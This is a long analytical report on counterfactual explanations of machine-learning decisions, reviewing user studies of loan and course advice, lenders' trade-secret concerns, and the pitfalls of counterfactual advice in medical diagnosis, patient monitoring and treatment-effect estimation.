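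Each student's CV showed four skills, rated from 0 to 5 stars. Each course added one star, and participants could choose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. The instructions described the students as short of money and at risk of eviction, so a good plan had to get the student accepted quickly. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters, the fastest possible, and 1 cent for one that took three.

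A hidden scoring rule gave the skills weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per star. The counterfactual showed the nearest CV that the rule would accept, and the reason codes ranked the three skills with the largest weights. Neither explanation took the timetable into account. In some tasks, all seven successful combinations of courses fitted into two semesters. In others, only one combination did, and following the counterfactual took three semesters.

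Suppose a student needs 2.1 more points and the three skills with the most weight are algebra, statistics and calculus (the subjects and the shortfall are made up). The counterfactual recommends two algebra courses and one in statistics, which add 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1. If algebra runs only in the second and third semesters, this takes three semesters. One algebra course, two in statistics and one in calculus also add 2.1, and could fit into two semesters. The counterfactual doesn't show that statistics could stand in for algebra. A student who knows that statistics ranks just below algebra might try this swap, though the ranking isn't enough to tell whether it will work.

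Upadhyay and colleagues ran three experiments, each comparing reason codes with another format. Excluding people who failed attention checks, the experiments had 100, 100 and 102 participants. The semester figures are averages for successful plans only.

| Experiment and format | Plans that succeeded | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable conflicts | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
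| 1, one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1, reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2, bars showing each skill's weight | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2, reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3, two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| 3, reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

In the first experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues expected counterfactuals to produce more successful plans, but found no detectable difference. Counterfactuals led to slightly faster plans when the timetable fitted the advice and much slower ones when it didn't. Every successful plan took two or three semesters. When the timetable didn't fit, plans made with counterfactuals averaged 2.90 semesters, so about nine in ten took the extra semester, compared with about half for reason codes. Most participants followed the counterfactual. They also liked it better because it was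 specific and gave them numbers to aim for.

The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart of the kind often used for SHAP and LIME. The bars showed how much each skill counted relative to the others, but not the actual weights. This extra information didn't help, and plans were slightly slower when the timetable conflicted. Some participants seem to have focused on the longest bar. One took two courses in the top skill because it looked almost twice as important as the others.

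Showing participants two counterfactuals raised the success rate almost 16 points above that of reason codes, a much better result than one might expect from the first experiment. On some timetables in this experiment, one counterfactual took two semesters and the other took three. Participants mostly chose the faster one, and successful plans averaged 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. When neither counterfactual fitted, participants mostly followed one anyway, and some felt they had no choice.

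Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond counterfactuals and, when they do use them, offer several. There is a strong case for offering several, especially if the options differ enough for one to suit circumstances the lender doesn't know about. The semester figures make the case for reason codes look stronger than it is, because they leave out failed plans, and in the third experiment more than a quarter of the plans based on reason codes failed. A student who spends two semesters on the wrong courses may be worse off than one whose plan works but takes a semester longer.

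The reason codes in these experiments were also more useful than the ones lenders send, because they ranked skills by weight and every course added one star, so the top skill was always the one where a course helped most. Lenders' reason codes rank features by how much they counted against the person, which doesn't show how much a $500 raise would help compared with closing a loan.

The conflicting timetables were designed to be difficult for counterfactuals. Upadhyay and colleagues see the results as proof that counterfactuals can fail this way, and argue that hidden circumstances matter even more in real life. Their argument is plausible, but the experiments can't show how often such circumstances make the lender's advice the wrong choice.

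### One target or a range of values

A counterfactual can also give a range for each feature instead of a single value. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a study of 252 people in the US, using mock loan refusals from a random forest. The model used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Each person saw either single values or ranges, presented as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines.

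For the loan applicant in the earlier examples, a single-value explanation might be an income of $3,000, utilisation of 50% and two open loans. A range explanation might be an income of at least $3,000, utilisation of 50% or less and no more than two loans. Every combination within those limits scores at least 0, so she knows that 45% utilisation would work too.

Participants answered twelve questions of three kinds. They had to pick the change most likely to get an application approved, predict the decision on a new application, and say which feature of an approved application would put the approval most at risk if it changed. The table gives average scores.

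| | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| How well people felt they understood, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confidence in their predictions, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Participants who saw ranges did better on all three kinds of question, partly because ranges contain more information. However well someone understands the explanation, a single approved point can't tell them whether a nearby application would pass, because that application may fall on the other side of the boundary. Many participants who saw only a point still judged applications by how close they were to it. Those with ranges could check whether each value fell within its limits. But the questions tested what ranges are good at showing, so the gap may be smaller for someone planning what to do over the next year.

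The style of presentation had no clear effect on understanding, but it did affect speed. People took an average of 6.0 minutes with number lines and 8.2 with sentences. VanNostrand and colleagues kept the content and colours the same across the three styles, so bolder designs might still affect understanding.

More than a quarter of participants understood the advice but said they were confused about why the model required particular values, for instance when they were advised to ask for a larger loan. A few suspected that the lender had a hidden motive. Neither ranges nor single values explain the reason for these requirements.

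Both studies found that one exact target is too little for most people to plan with. Participants in the internship task needed to know what they could do instead, and two suitable counterfactuals help with this. In the loan task, they needed to know how far they could stray from the target, which ranges help to show. Neither study showed participants several ranges together with reason codes, although a letter combining them would be easy to test.

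The studies disagree about whether people can tell when an explanation is helping them. VanNostrand and colleagues found that people who felt they understood more, or answered more confidently, also tended to get more answers right. In Upadhyay and colleagues' study, around three-quarters of participants preferred the format that led to slower plans when the timetable conflicted. They had not seen the two formats' results side by side, so they may have judged the formats by how easy they were to follow. A lender that chooses a format by asking customers which letter they like could therefore choose one that helps them less.

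### Nobody has followed the real applicants

Both studies used role play. Upadhyay and colleagues' participants chose courses for invented students, and VanNostrand and colleagues' participants answered questions about loans they hadn't asked for. Choosing an algebra course on a screen takes a second, but paying off $2,000 of card debt may take a year, during which people may give up, lose their job or try another lender. Studies of which changes people would be willing to make have the same limitation, because their participants were also imagining a refusal.

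No published field study appears to have given real rejected applicants different kinds of explanation and followed them to a second decision. A lender could run one by randomly varying its letters, as long as each version met its legal duties. It would need to record who reapplied, how long they took, who got approved and who repaid. Counting only those who reapplied would repeat the problem with the semester figures, since the people the letter helped least would drop out of the results.

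### Why lenders hold back

The simplest way to help an applicant plan would be to let her test any change on the lender's model. Upadhyay and colleagues ruled this out in their experiments because institutions resist it, partly because they fear applicants will game the model and partly to protect trade secrets. They warn that accepting this limit may consistently favour institutions over the people they turn down.

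The fear about trade secrets has some basis. Suppose the lender shows the applicant three routes to a score of exactly 0: cutting utilisation to 50%, raising her income to $4,600, or closing both loans and cutting utilisation to 75%. If she guesses that the score is a weighted sum, she can work out the whole rule:

1. Earning $1,600 more does the same as cutting utilisation by 40 points, so 10 points of utilisation are worth $400 a month.
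2. With both loans closed she can stop at 75% instead of 50%. Two loans are therefore worth 25 points of utilisation, or $1,000 a month, which makes each loan worth $500.
3. Any of the three routes then gives the score she has to reach.

Copying a linear model with 20 features would take at least 20 counterfactual examples, and copying a forest or neural network would take many more. But a competitor could collect letters from many people or submit made-up applications. Ranges can reveal more than single values, because the edge of a range may show where approval stops. Reason codes reveal much less because they contain no target values. This helps explain why lenders are comfortable with them.

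The risk of gaming justifies withholding some details more than others. A lender that discloses its use of credit utilisation has to worry that applicants will raise their card limits without reducing their debt. If the lender uses the amount of debt instead, the obvious response to disclosure is to pay some off, which is what the lender wants.

Counterfactuals can also expose other customers' data. FACE does this directly by suggesting real records, but methods that generate synthetic records can still reveal who was in the training data. Models often fit the records they trained on more closely than new ones, so the nearest counterfactual may be further away for people whose records were used in training. Someone who already knows a person's details could request a counterfactual for them and use the distance to guess whether the lender had trained on that person's record. The accuracy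 of this attack, called membership inference, depends on how closely the model fits its training data. Rounding the targets or limiting requests would make it harder.

In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that a company that wants to withhold information to protect trade secrets or other people's data has to give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Vienna court's expert had also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. A judge could use such a list to check whether the company had treated her like everyone else, without showing her anyone else's score.

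## Medical diagnosis from a single set of measurements

A lender can give a rejected loan applicant the different decision she wants, but changing a model's prediction of liver disease won't make the patient's liver healthy. If someone altered the patient's test results until the model predicted "healthy", the patient would still have the disease, and a doctor who believed the prediction might stop treating it.

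A patient can't reapply, either, because a second blood test is useful only for showing what is happening in the body. It shows less if someone has raised or lowered the result directly. Many columns in medical data are effect variables, meaning that their values result from the disease, and doctors call these measurements markers. Damaged liver cells release the enzyme AST into the blood, for example, so a high AST level suggests liver damage but doesn't cause it.

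### Lowering a marker without treating the disease

Suppose 30% of the people a clinic tests have a disease. A marker is high in 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Among 1,000 people, that gives:

| | Sick | Healthy | Total | Share who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High marker | 270 | 140 | 410 | 66% |
| Low marker | 30 | 560 | 590 | 5% |

A good model given only the marker will predict a 66% chance of disease for a patient with a high marker and a 5% chance for one with a low marker. A correct counterfactual explanation for the first patient is "if your marker had been low, your predicted risk would have been 5%".

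Suppose a drug lowers the marker and does nothing else, and all 410 people with a high marker take it. The model now gives each of them a 5% risk, which would mean about 21 are sick, but 270 still are. Validity is 100%, yet the clinic can no longer identify most of the sick people. If it refits the model on the new results, everyone has a low marker and a predicted risk of 30%, so the test no longer distinguishes sick people from healthy ones.

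The table would look the same if the marker caused the disease instead of the disease raising the marker, so one row of data per patient isn't enough to tell which is true. If the marker did cause the disease, and nothing else influenced both, lowering it early enough would cut the risk for those 410 people from 66% to 5%. The probability of disease given a low marker is 5% in both cases, but the probability given do(marker = low), which means setting everyone's marker to low, is 30% if the disease raises the marker and 5% if the marker causes the disease.

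Even advice about a real cause of a disease can come too late to prevent it. A diagnostic model predicts whether a patient already has the disease, and giving up smoking makes lung cancer less likely but doesn't remove a tumour. Some measurements are both a sign of disease and a cause of harm. For example, doctors diagnose diabetes by blood glucose and treat it partly by lowering glucose, because high levels are themselves harmful.

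In *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, Boge and Mosig (2024) point out that most diagnostic systems only associate data with disease, whereas a claim about treatment needs evidence from an intervention, normally a randomised trial. One could in theory test a medical counterfactual by changing the patient to match it and seeing whether the disease goes away, but they write that it is generally impossible to alter one specific metabolic factor.

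### What published counterfactuals tell patients to change

Wachter and colleagues' 2017 article includes an example using data on diabetes among women of Pima heritage. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* (Nahar, Siam and colleagues, 2026) and *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) used DiCE to generate counterfactuals. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (Sin and Toutounchian, 2025) tested a new geometric search on heart disease data, among others. None of the four papers reports that clinicians judged the counterfactuals, and none tested what happens to patients who make the changes.

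| Study | What changes the prediction | What the search could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues, diabetes | Insulin two hours into a test, in one case with glucose | Eight features, within the range of the data |
| Nahar and colleagues, heart disease | To high risk: greater age, higher blood pressure or heart rate. To low risk: a different sex, with lower blood pressure, blood sugar or heart rate | No stated limits; age and sex both changed |
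| Alalawi, hepatitis C | Albumin, bilirubin and liver enzymes | Ten blood tests, within 3.5 standard deviations of the mean; age and sex fixed |
| Sin and Toutounchian, heart disease | Only average distances reported | Continuous features, by up to 20% of the patient's value |

Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to be different for each woman to have a risk score of 0.5. They found that one woman would have scored 0.51 with an insulin level of 154.3. This explanation leaves out her actual level, so she can't tell from it whether her insulin is too high or too low, and she couldn't set it to 154.3 anyway. They compare such explanations to a doctor's warning about a body mass index above 40, but a patient can try to lose weight, whereas the insulin reading measures the body's response to a test. They accept that doctors choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals from an accurate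 causal model.

*Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) contains a later and worse diabetes example. It asked people to imagine being 31 and at increased risk of diabetes, with advice to lower their glucose from 173 to 130 and raise their insulin from 160 to 181. The same survey page gave the normal range for insulin as 16 to 166, so the advice would take a normal reading out of range. People rated how satisfying and feasible the advice was, which doesn't show whether it would be safe.

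Nahar and colleagues describe their counterfactuals as minor, plausible changes. One of them makes a low-risk patient high-risk by adding 0.4 standard deviations, or just under four years, to their age. This is a reasonable explanation because it shows how near the patient is to the model's threshold. The changes to maximum heart rate, the highest rate recorded for the patient, are much stranger. When converted to beats a minute using the averages in the paper, one change raises the rate from about 123 to 218 to make a patient high-risk, and another lowers it from about 134 to 39 to make a patient low-risk. Both new values fall outside the data's range of 60 to 202. Both changes also go against the model's overall pattern, in which a higher maximum heart rate means less risk. Other features change at the same time, so the heart rate may not be what flips the prediction.

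All three counterfactuals that make the high-risk patient low-risk change the patient's sex. Nahar and colleagues say that such changes aren't actionable and recommend using the results for auditing. They also suggest that counterfactuals could give doctors and patients goals to discuss, such as less ST depression and lower LDL cholesterol. LDL cholesterol is a cause of heart attacks, so lowering it makes them less likely, while ST depression is a marker, a dip in the heart's electrical trace that can mean the muscle is short of blood.

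Alalawi fixed age and sex and treated the ten blood tests as modifiable. To make a patient with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) look like a healthy blood donor, one counterfactual raised albumin by 2.5 standard deviations and bilirubin by 2.2. Higher albumin is usually a good sign because the liver makes it, but higher bilirubin is usually a bad sign because the liver clears it from the blood. The permitted range didn't prevent this because it limits how extreme the final value can be, not the direction of the change. A doctor can raise albumin with an infusion, but that doesn't repair the liver.

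Antiviral drugs clear hepatitis C in about 95% of treated patients, and liver enzymes typically return to normal within two weeks. The model has no column for treatment, and a search can only change the columns it has, so it can recommend normal enzyme levels but not the drugs that produce them. Alalawi states that the counterfactuals are not treatment recommendations and that a liver specialist should review each one.

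Sin and Toutounchian have a more ambitious aim. They hope to use counterfactual changes to direct people towards "no disease", with a language model suggesting treatments. Their method picks pairs of people whom the model correctly puts in different classes, and repeatedly halves the line between them to find where the prediction changes. It then looks for the nearest such point that the patient's fixed features allow. If there is none, it moves the patient as close to the boundary as the 20% limit permits. The result may not change the prediction, and they score it by its remaining distance to the boundary points the method found, which is the quantity the method minimises. They chose classification partly because a causal model is hard to build from such data. It is hard, but without one the suggested treatments would rest on a guess about whether a change treats the disease or only its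 marker.

It is easy to mistake a change in the prediction for a change in the patient's health. *Explainable AI meets Healthcare* (2020) describes counterfactuals as changes that could turn a patient's heart disease or breast cancer "from being fatal to non-fatal". *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways*, which uses data from wearable sensors, treats a validity of 100% as a sign of potential "clinical validity". Validity measures only whether the model's prediction changes, so the drug in the marker example would also score 100%.

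### Few patients, missing values and linked tests

Medical datasets are often small, and the group that matters most can be tiny. Alalawi used 615 records: 540 from blood donors, 24 from people with hepatitis, 21 from people with fibrosis (scarring at an earlier stage than cirrhosis) and 30 from people with cirrhosis. To balance the classes for training, Alalawi used SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by blending similar real ones. This turned 17 real fibrosis cases into 432 training cases, 96% of them artificial.

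The model behind the counterfactuals was 95% accurate on test data, but labelling everyone a donor would have been 88% accurate. The model recognised four of the six test patients with cirrhosis and three of the five with hepatitis. With so few patients, the results depend heavily on chance. Logistic regression had the best F-score on this test, 0.79, but averaged only 0.60 when Alalawi repeated the test on five splits of the data.

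The heart disease data probably still contained duplicate records when the model was tested. Nahar and colleagues write that they removed 272 duplicates from 1,190 records, leaving 918. However, their published accuracy of 93.697% matches 223 correct predictions out of 238, and 238 is a fifth of 1,190. If the duplicates remained, some patients may have appeared in both the training and the test data, which would make the model look better than it is.

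They also filled in missing values with an average or a constant, yet their summary lists minimums of 0 for cholesterol and resting blood pressure. No living patient has a blood pressure of 0, so these are presumably measurements that nobody took. A search run on such data could lead to advice that a patient move towards a value that means "not measured". Filling a gap with the average causes a milder error, in which the patient looks normal on that test and any advice starts from an invented number.

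Blood test results also tend to move together. Cholinesterase, an enzyme the liver makes, falls along with albumin as the liver fails, and Alalawi cites a correlation of 0.67 between them. Both should rise as the liver recovers. But when Alalawi ran DiCE again on what appears to be the same cirrhosis patient, all four new counterfactuals left albumin, cholinesterase and bilirubin almost unchanged. Two altered only ALT (another liver enzyme), cholesterol, creatinine and total protein. The model would then class the patient as a healthy donor even though two of the main signs of liver function still looked as they did with cirrhosis. The two runs also produced different changes because DiCE's random search had no fixed starting point.

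Using another model might change the advice again. Alalawi trained five models, all 94% or 95% accurate on the test data, and compared how SHAP ranked the features in each. The rankings of the three tree-based models correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.64 with those of the other two models. AST ranked first in all five. Alalawi generated counterfactuals from only one model, so we don't know whether they would also have changed the other four models' predictions.

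### Using counterfactuals to check a model

A counterfactual can help a doctor judge a model even when it is useless as advice. If the prediction for a patient with cirrhosis changes to "healthy donor" without any change in albumin or cholinesterase, a liver specialist has good reason to distrust the model. As with a loan refusal, a counterfactual can also point to a possible error in the data. If it shows that changing one insulin reading would change the prediction, a doctor can repeat the test.

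Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals*, started from the way doctors talk about their decisions. A doctor might say that they would have given a patient a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, if the patient's pressure had been lower and falling. The remark identifies the sign that the decision depended on, and is not advice to lower the patient's pressure. A counterfactual can likewise identify what a model's decision depended on.

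Models trained on 48 hours of intensive-care measurements predicted whether a patient would need a ventilator or a vasopressor within the next day. Three physicians rated counterfactuals for these predictions without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how many counterfactuals changed the prediction and how many the physicians found both plausible and relevant.

| Method | Ventilator: prediction changes | Ventilator: plausible and relevant | Vasopressor: prediction changes | Vasopressor: plausible and relevant |
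|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 100% | 40% | 100% | 23% |
| Nagesh and colleagues' autoencoder | 90% | 60% | 85% | 73% |

DiCE always changed the prediction, but in one case it did so by lowering a patient's blood oxygen from 98% to −98% and their heart rate from 60 to −60. This shows what the model predicts for impossible patients, which is little help in judging it on real ones. The autoencoder was clearly better, though the percentages could come from as few as 30 ratings per method and task. The models also learned which treatments doctors gave, so a sensible counterfactual shows that a model imitates doctors for understandable reasons, but it doesn't show that the treatment was right.

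Clinicians may find other kinds of explanation more useful than counterfactuals. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five invented patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. Each participant saw feature attributions, counterfactuals and if-then rules for every patient. All three increased participants' trust in and understanding of the model, and influenced which features they thought important. Attributions had the strongest effects, and nearly half of the participants preferred to see several kinds together.

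Greater trust in a model is only good if the model is right. An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so Brown and colleagues' study couldn't show whether explanations help clinicians notice a model's mistakes. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) comes closer to testing this, although it used images rather than tabular data. Compared with older explanations, counterfactuals made radiologists slightly more confident in the model's correct findings of disease. They did not detectably change confidence in its false alarms, whereas explanations that helped radiologists spot mistakes would have reduced it.

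### From a hypothesis to a treatment

Counterfactuals may also suggest ideas for research. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* argues that, if they are realistic enough, they can pick out important markers and help researchers form hypotheses about how a disease progresses. If many counterfactuals for a disease lower the level of the same substance, researchers could investigate whether it causes the disease and look for a safe way to lower it in a trial. An ordinary correlation might suggest the same hypothesis, though, and none of these studies shows that counterfactuals find better candidates than correlations do.

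Hospitals can test medical AI by measuring its effect on patients. Boge and Mosig cite a review of 86 randomised trials, and a separate trial with more than 15,000 patients in which an AI alert for heart traces was associated with fewer deaths within 90 days. A hospital could test counterfactual advice in the same way, by giving it to the doctors of some patients and not others and recording who recovers.

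Such a trial would need advice that a doctor can carry out. *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* describes a system that predicts how patients will fare after a heart attack. The clinician selects features they can influence, such as a drug, and sets limits on the dose. DiCE then changes only those features. A doctor can change a dose directly, which is a clear advantage over advice to raise a patient's albumin. But the model learns from the records of past patients, where a drug that helps can look harmful because doctors often give the strongest treatment to the sickest.

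## Patients followed over time

Treatment can shape a model's predictions even if the data have no column for it. In the mid-1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program produced the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below that of pneumonia patients in general. A hospital relying on a model trained on these records could therefore send asthma patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

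Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data, which cover 14,199 patients and 46 features, using a model that adds up separate contributions from each feature and a few pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The original team had also trained a more accurate neural network but never used it on patients, because nobody could tell what other such patterns it had learned.

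### What a search would make of the asthma model

Suppose a hospital treats patients at home if their predicted risk of death is below 10%, and a history of asthma lowers the predicted log odds of death by 0.3 (both figures are invented). A patient without asthma has a predicted risk of 12%. Changing asthma from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk to 9%, so a counterfactual search could return "if you had a history of asthma, we would have treated you at home".

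Making asthma immutable, the obvious fix, would leave the model underestimating the danger of sending asthma patients home. The search might then return a lower temperature or a slower breathing rate, which sounds more sensible, but the constraint would remove the one result that would have alerted a doctor to the problem. People also usually run these searches for patients with an unfavourable prediction. The asthma patients in danger have a favourable one, so nobody would ask for their counterfactuals.

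Caruana (2017) says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that deleting the asthma column doesn't work either. A model retrained without a feature can shift that feature's effect to related ones, such as wheezing, which is also in these data. Caruana and colleagues instead keep asthma in the training data and then edit its contribution, setting it to zero or making it raise the risk. This requires a model whose contributions a person can read and change. It also requires medical knowledge, because if most of the patients with asthma received intensive care, the records can't show how much riskier asthma would be without it.

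Caruana adds that the unedited model would suit an insurer, which needs to know how patients fare under the care they actually get. The model's predictions become dangerous when a hospital uses them to decide who gets that care.

The same problem appears in intensive care. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) describes a way to find it by asking clinicians to estimate the risk of various groups of patients and looking for groups where their ranking differs from the recorded death rates. One such group was patients with very low scores on a test of consciousness. Of the 6,493 with a breathing tube, 19% died, compared with 28% of the 1,236 without one. A model with no column for the tube would underestimate the danger of a low score for patients without a tube.

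### Changes that take weeks

Even if the records include every treatment, one changed row is a poor description of a treatment that takes weeks. Suppose a patient's average glucose is 20 mg/dL above target, and a clinic's model flags anyone who is more than 15 above target at the end of week four. In this invented example, her glucose changes each week as follows:

excess at end of week = 0.8 × excess at start + 4 − 2 × extra hours of walking

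Without extra walking, the excess stays at 20. The nearest counterfactual is "if your excess had been 15 in week four, we would not have flagged you", which doesn't include an action she could take. One extra hour of walking a week would lower the excess to 18, 16.4, 15.1 and 14.1 over four weeks. If she then stopped, it would rise to 15.3 a week later.

She could also do nothing for three weeks and then walk 2.5 extra hours in the fourth, which would bring the excess to exactly 15. A search that minimises total hours would return this plan, because it takes 2.5 hours instead of four. But this plan is worse for her health, because her glucose stays high for most of the month.

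A search can also go wrong if it treats each week's glucose as a separate column. It might halve the excess in week two but leave it at 20 in week three, when by the equation it would fall to 12. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, argue that existing methods for data over time share this flaw, partly because they borrow their distance measures from methods for ordinary tables. They propose changing the input at one point in time, modelling the effect on everything that follows, and only then checking the prediction. They also want advice to consist of sustained changes that patients can make towards a goal, such as changing how much they walk, rather than edits to a heart trace, which patients can't make.

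This is a convincing account of what advice should look like, but it requires a causal model of how each week affects the next. Many weeks of records aren't enough to build one, because doctors and patients change what they do in response to earlier results.

### How noise affects the counterfactuals

Chukwu and colleagues also tested whether small variations in measurement would invalidate counterfactuals. They trained a neural network on each of four datasets of heart traces or epilepsy-related signals and generated counterfactuals with four methods. They then added random noise to the original recordings and the counterfactuals.

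On one set of heart traces, each with 96 measurements, 10% to 40% of attempts to generate a counterfactual failed before the researchers added any noise. They then added noise equal to 40% of a recording's standard deviation to the successful counterfactuals. Fewer than 40% of those from two methods, NG-CF and TSEvo, kept the intended prediction. Over 65% of the corresponding original recordings kept their predictions even with three times as much noise.

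CoMTE's counterfactuals were more robust, probably because CoMTE replaces the recording with a real one from the other class. But it changed almost every measurement, and its counterfactuals were two to five times as far from the originals as TSEvo's. As with loan advice, staying close to the original can make a counterfactual less robust.

Noise of 40% is quite large for a "minor" variation, and the recordings are short signals rather than weeks of patient data. The test shows that these counterfactuals are much less stable than real recordings. It doesn't show whether temporally coherent advice would be more stable, because none of the four methods models the later effects of a change.

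### Advice about food, insulin and stress

Some researchers want people to use counterfactuals to change their daily behaviour. *GlyTwin* (Arefeen, Khamesian and colleagues, 2025) suggests changes to meals and insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. *MetaPlate* (Arefeen, Johnston and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) suggests meals that should keep healthy adults' glucose at or below 140 mg/dL. *Counterfactual Modeling With Fine-Tuned LLMs for Health Intervention Design* (Soumma, Arefeen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to suggest changes that should lower a stress score from a wearable device.

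| | GlyTwin | MetaPlate | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50, for about 26 days | 13, for about 10 days, plus 12 from a laboratory study | 1,067, for 10 days |
| Features | 11, of which 4 can change | 17, of which 3 can change | 12, of which 8 can change |
| Validity | 86% | 66% | 98% to 99% |
| Plausibility | 100% | No score, but dietitians rated the meals | 99% |
| Did anyone follow the advice? | No | No | No |

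The validity figures aren't comparable. GlyTwin tested its suggestions with a separate model, while the other two projects used the same model they had used to find the suggestions. Plausibility means only that the suggested values fall within the ranges in the data.

GlyTwin can change the amount of carbohydrate, the dose and timing of insulin, and the glucose level before the meal. In one example, its recommendation for a 69-year-old woman with a glucose level of 149 was to eat 10 grams less carbohydrate and wait for her glucose to fall before eating. But her glucose was rising slightly, so waiting might not have lowered it. The search can lower the starting level while leaving the upward trend unchanged, which is the kind of inconsistency Chukwu and colleagues warn about.

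For 23 of 130 meals followed by high glucose, GlyTwin suggested taking insulin later, although late insulin is a common cause of high glucose after meals. The researchers suspect the delay avoids several doses close together, which can push glucose dangerously low. They also offer a version that can only move insulin earlier. Its validity was the same, but in a simulator of the body's response to food and insulin, the share of suggestions that kept glucose in the target range fell from 90% to 87%. The simulator is the more important safety check because GlyTwin's own model only distinguishes high from normal glucose, so it can't predict low glucose.

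MetaPlate has a similar constraint, which stops it from recommending more carbohydrate to lower glucose. The constraint is sensible, but if the model has learned a wrong relationship between carbohydrate and glucose, the constraint will hide the error, just as holding asthma fixed would. The advice on protein and fat would still come from the same model. The model's typical error is about 18 mg/dL, so a meal with a predicted glucose level of exactly 140 mg/dL has roughly an even chance of taking the person above the limit.

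A language model then turns MetaPlate's targets for carbohydrate, protein and fat into a meal. Dietitians disliked the first meals, and one commented, "this is a snack, not a meal". After the researchers rewrote the prompt, the dietitians' average rating of how likely they were to recommend a meal rose from 3.5 to 7.1 out of 10. Four dietitians took part in the first round and six in the second, so differences between the raters could explain part of the rise.

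### Language models as the search method

Soumma and colleagues gave language models a person's data and asked for the smallest realistic change that would flip a separate classifier's prediction. Mayne and colleagues instead asked models to explain their own predictions. In Soumma's study, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, succeeded in 62% to 68% of cases before fine-tuning and 98% to 99% afterwards. DiCE succeeded in 58% to 67%.

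The classifier may be much less reliable than these figures suggest. A neural network trained on the full data was 72% accurate at telling high stress from moderate stress. The stress label is a score that a watch calculates from variation in the heartbeat, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that someone feels less stressed.

For an 81-year-old with high stress, the language model suggested raising deep sleep from 30% to 35% and REM sleep from 15% to 20%, and lowering glucose from 211 to 180 mg/dL. These are results someone might hope for rather than actions they could take. Soumma and colleagues criticise DiCE for changing sleep stages that people can't control, but their own example does the same. *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways* gives examples that are easier to act on, such as eating more fibre or spending much more time walking.

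Counterfactuals can be useful to researchers even if nobody follows them. Soumma and colleagues removed half the training examples from one or both classes, then added counterfactuals from the fine-tuned Llama. Adding the counterfactuals raised the classifier's F-score by about 20% on average, compared with training on the reduced data alone. This is a good result for data augmentation, but the experiment did not test whether the suggested changes would reduce stress.

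### When stopping a drug lowers the predicted risk

Unlike a change in a model's prediction, a treatment effect is the difference that a treatment makes to the patient's real outcome:

effect = P(Y = 1 given x and do(treat)) − P(Y = 1 given x and do(don't treat))

Y = 1 here means the bad outcome, so a helpful treatment has a negative effect. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, show how much a treatment's effect can differ from the change in a model's prediction. A model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. Changing the medication input to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. A counterfactual search that can change this input might therefore recommend that she stop taking her medication.

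This is probably because people who take the medication were already at higher risk. The invented figures below give almost the same predictions, even though the drug helps everyone in them.

| | Share of those on the drug | Their risk | Share of those not on it | Their risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past high blood pressure | 80% | 12% | 20% | 15% |
| No past high blood pressure | 20% | 5% | 80% | 6% |
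| Everyone | 100% | 10.6% | 100% | 7.8% |

If the woman has had high blood pressure, stopping the drug would raise her risk from 12% to 15%. A model without a column for her history can't show this.

A counterfactual explanation requires only a person's row and a model to query, but estimating a treatment effect requires data that show what would happen under each choice. A randomised trial assigns treatment at random, so the groups are comparable. Van Geloven and colleagues write that purely predictive methods can estimate risk under each treatment only from trial data. But trials are often small, and their strict entry rules exclude many of the patients a doctor sees.

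Researchers can use ordinary medical records instead if they can defend several assumptions. The other features in the model must account for every common cause of treatment and outcome, and the way people were selected for the data must not create a false link between the two. These features must also not be consequences of the treatment. For example, in a study of more than 17 million adults in the UK, the model gave smokers a lower risk of dying from Covid than non-smokers, probably because it also included lung diseases that smoking causes. Policymakers in France almost excluded smokers from protective measures as a result.

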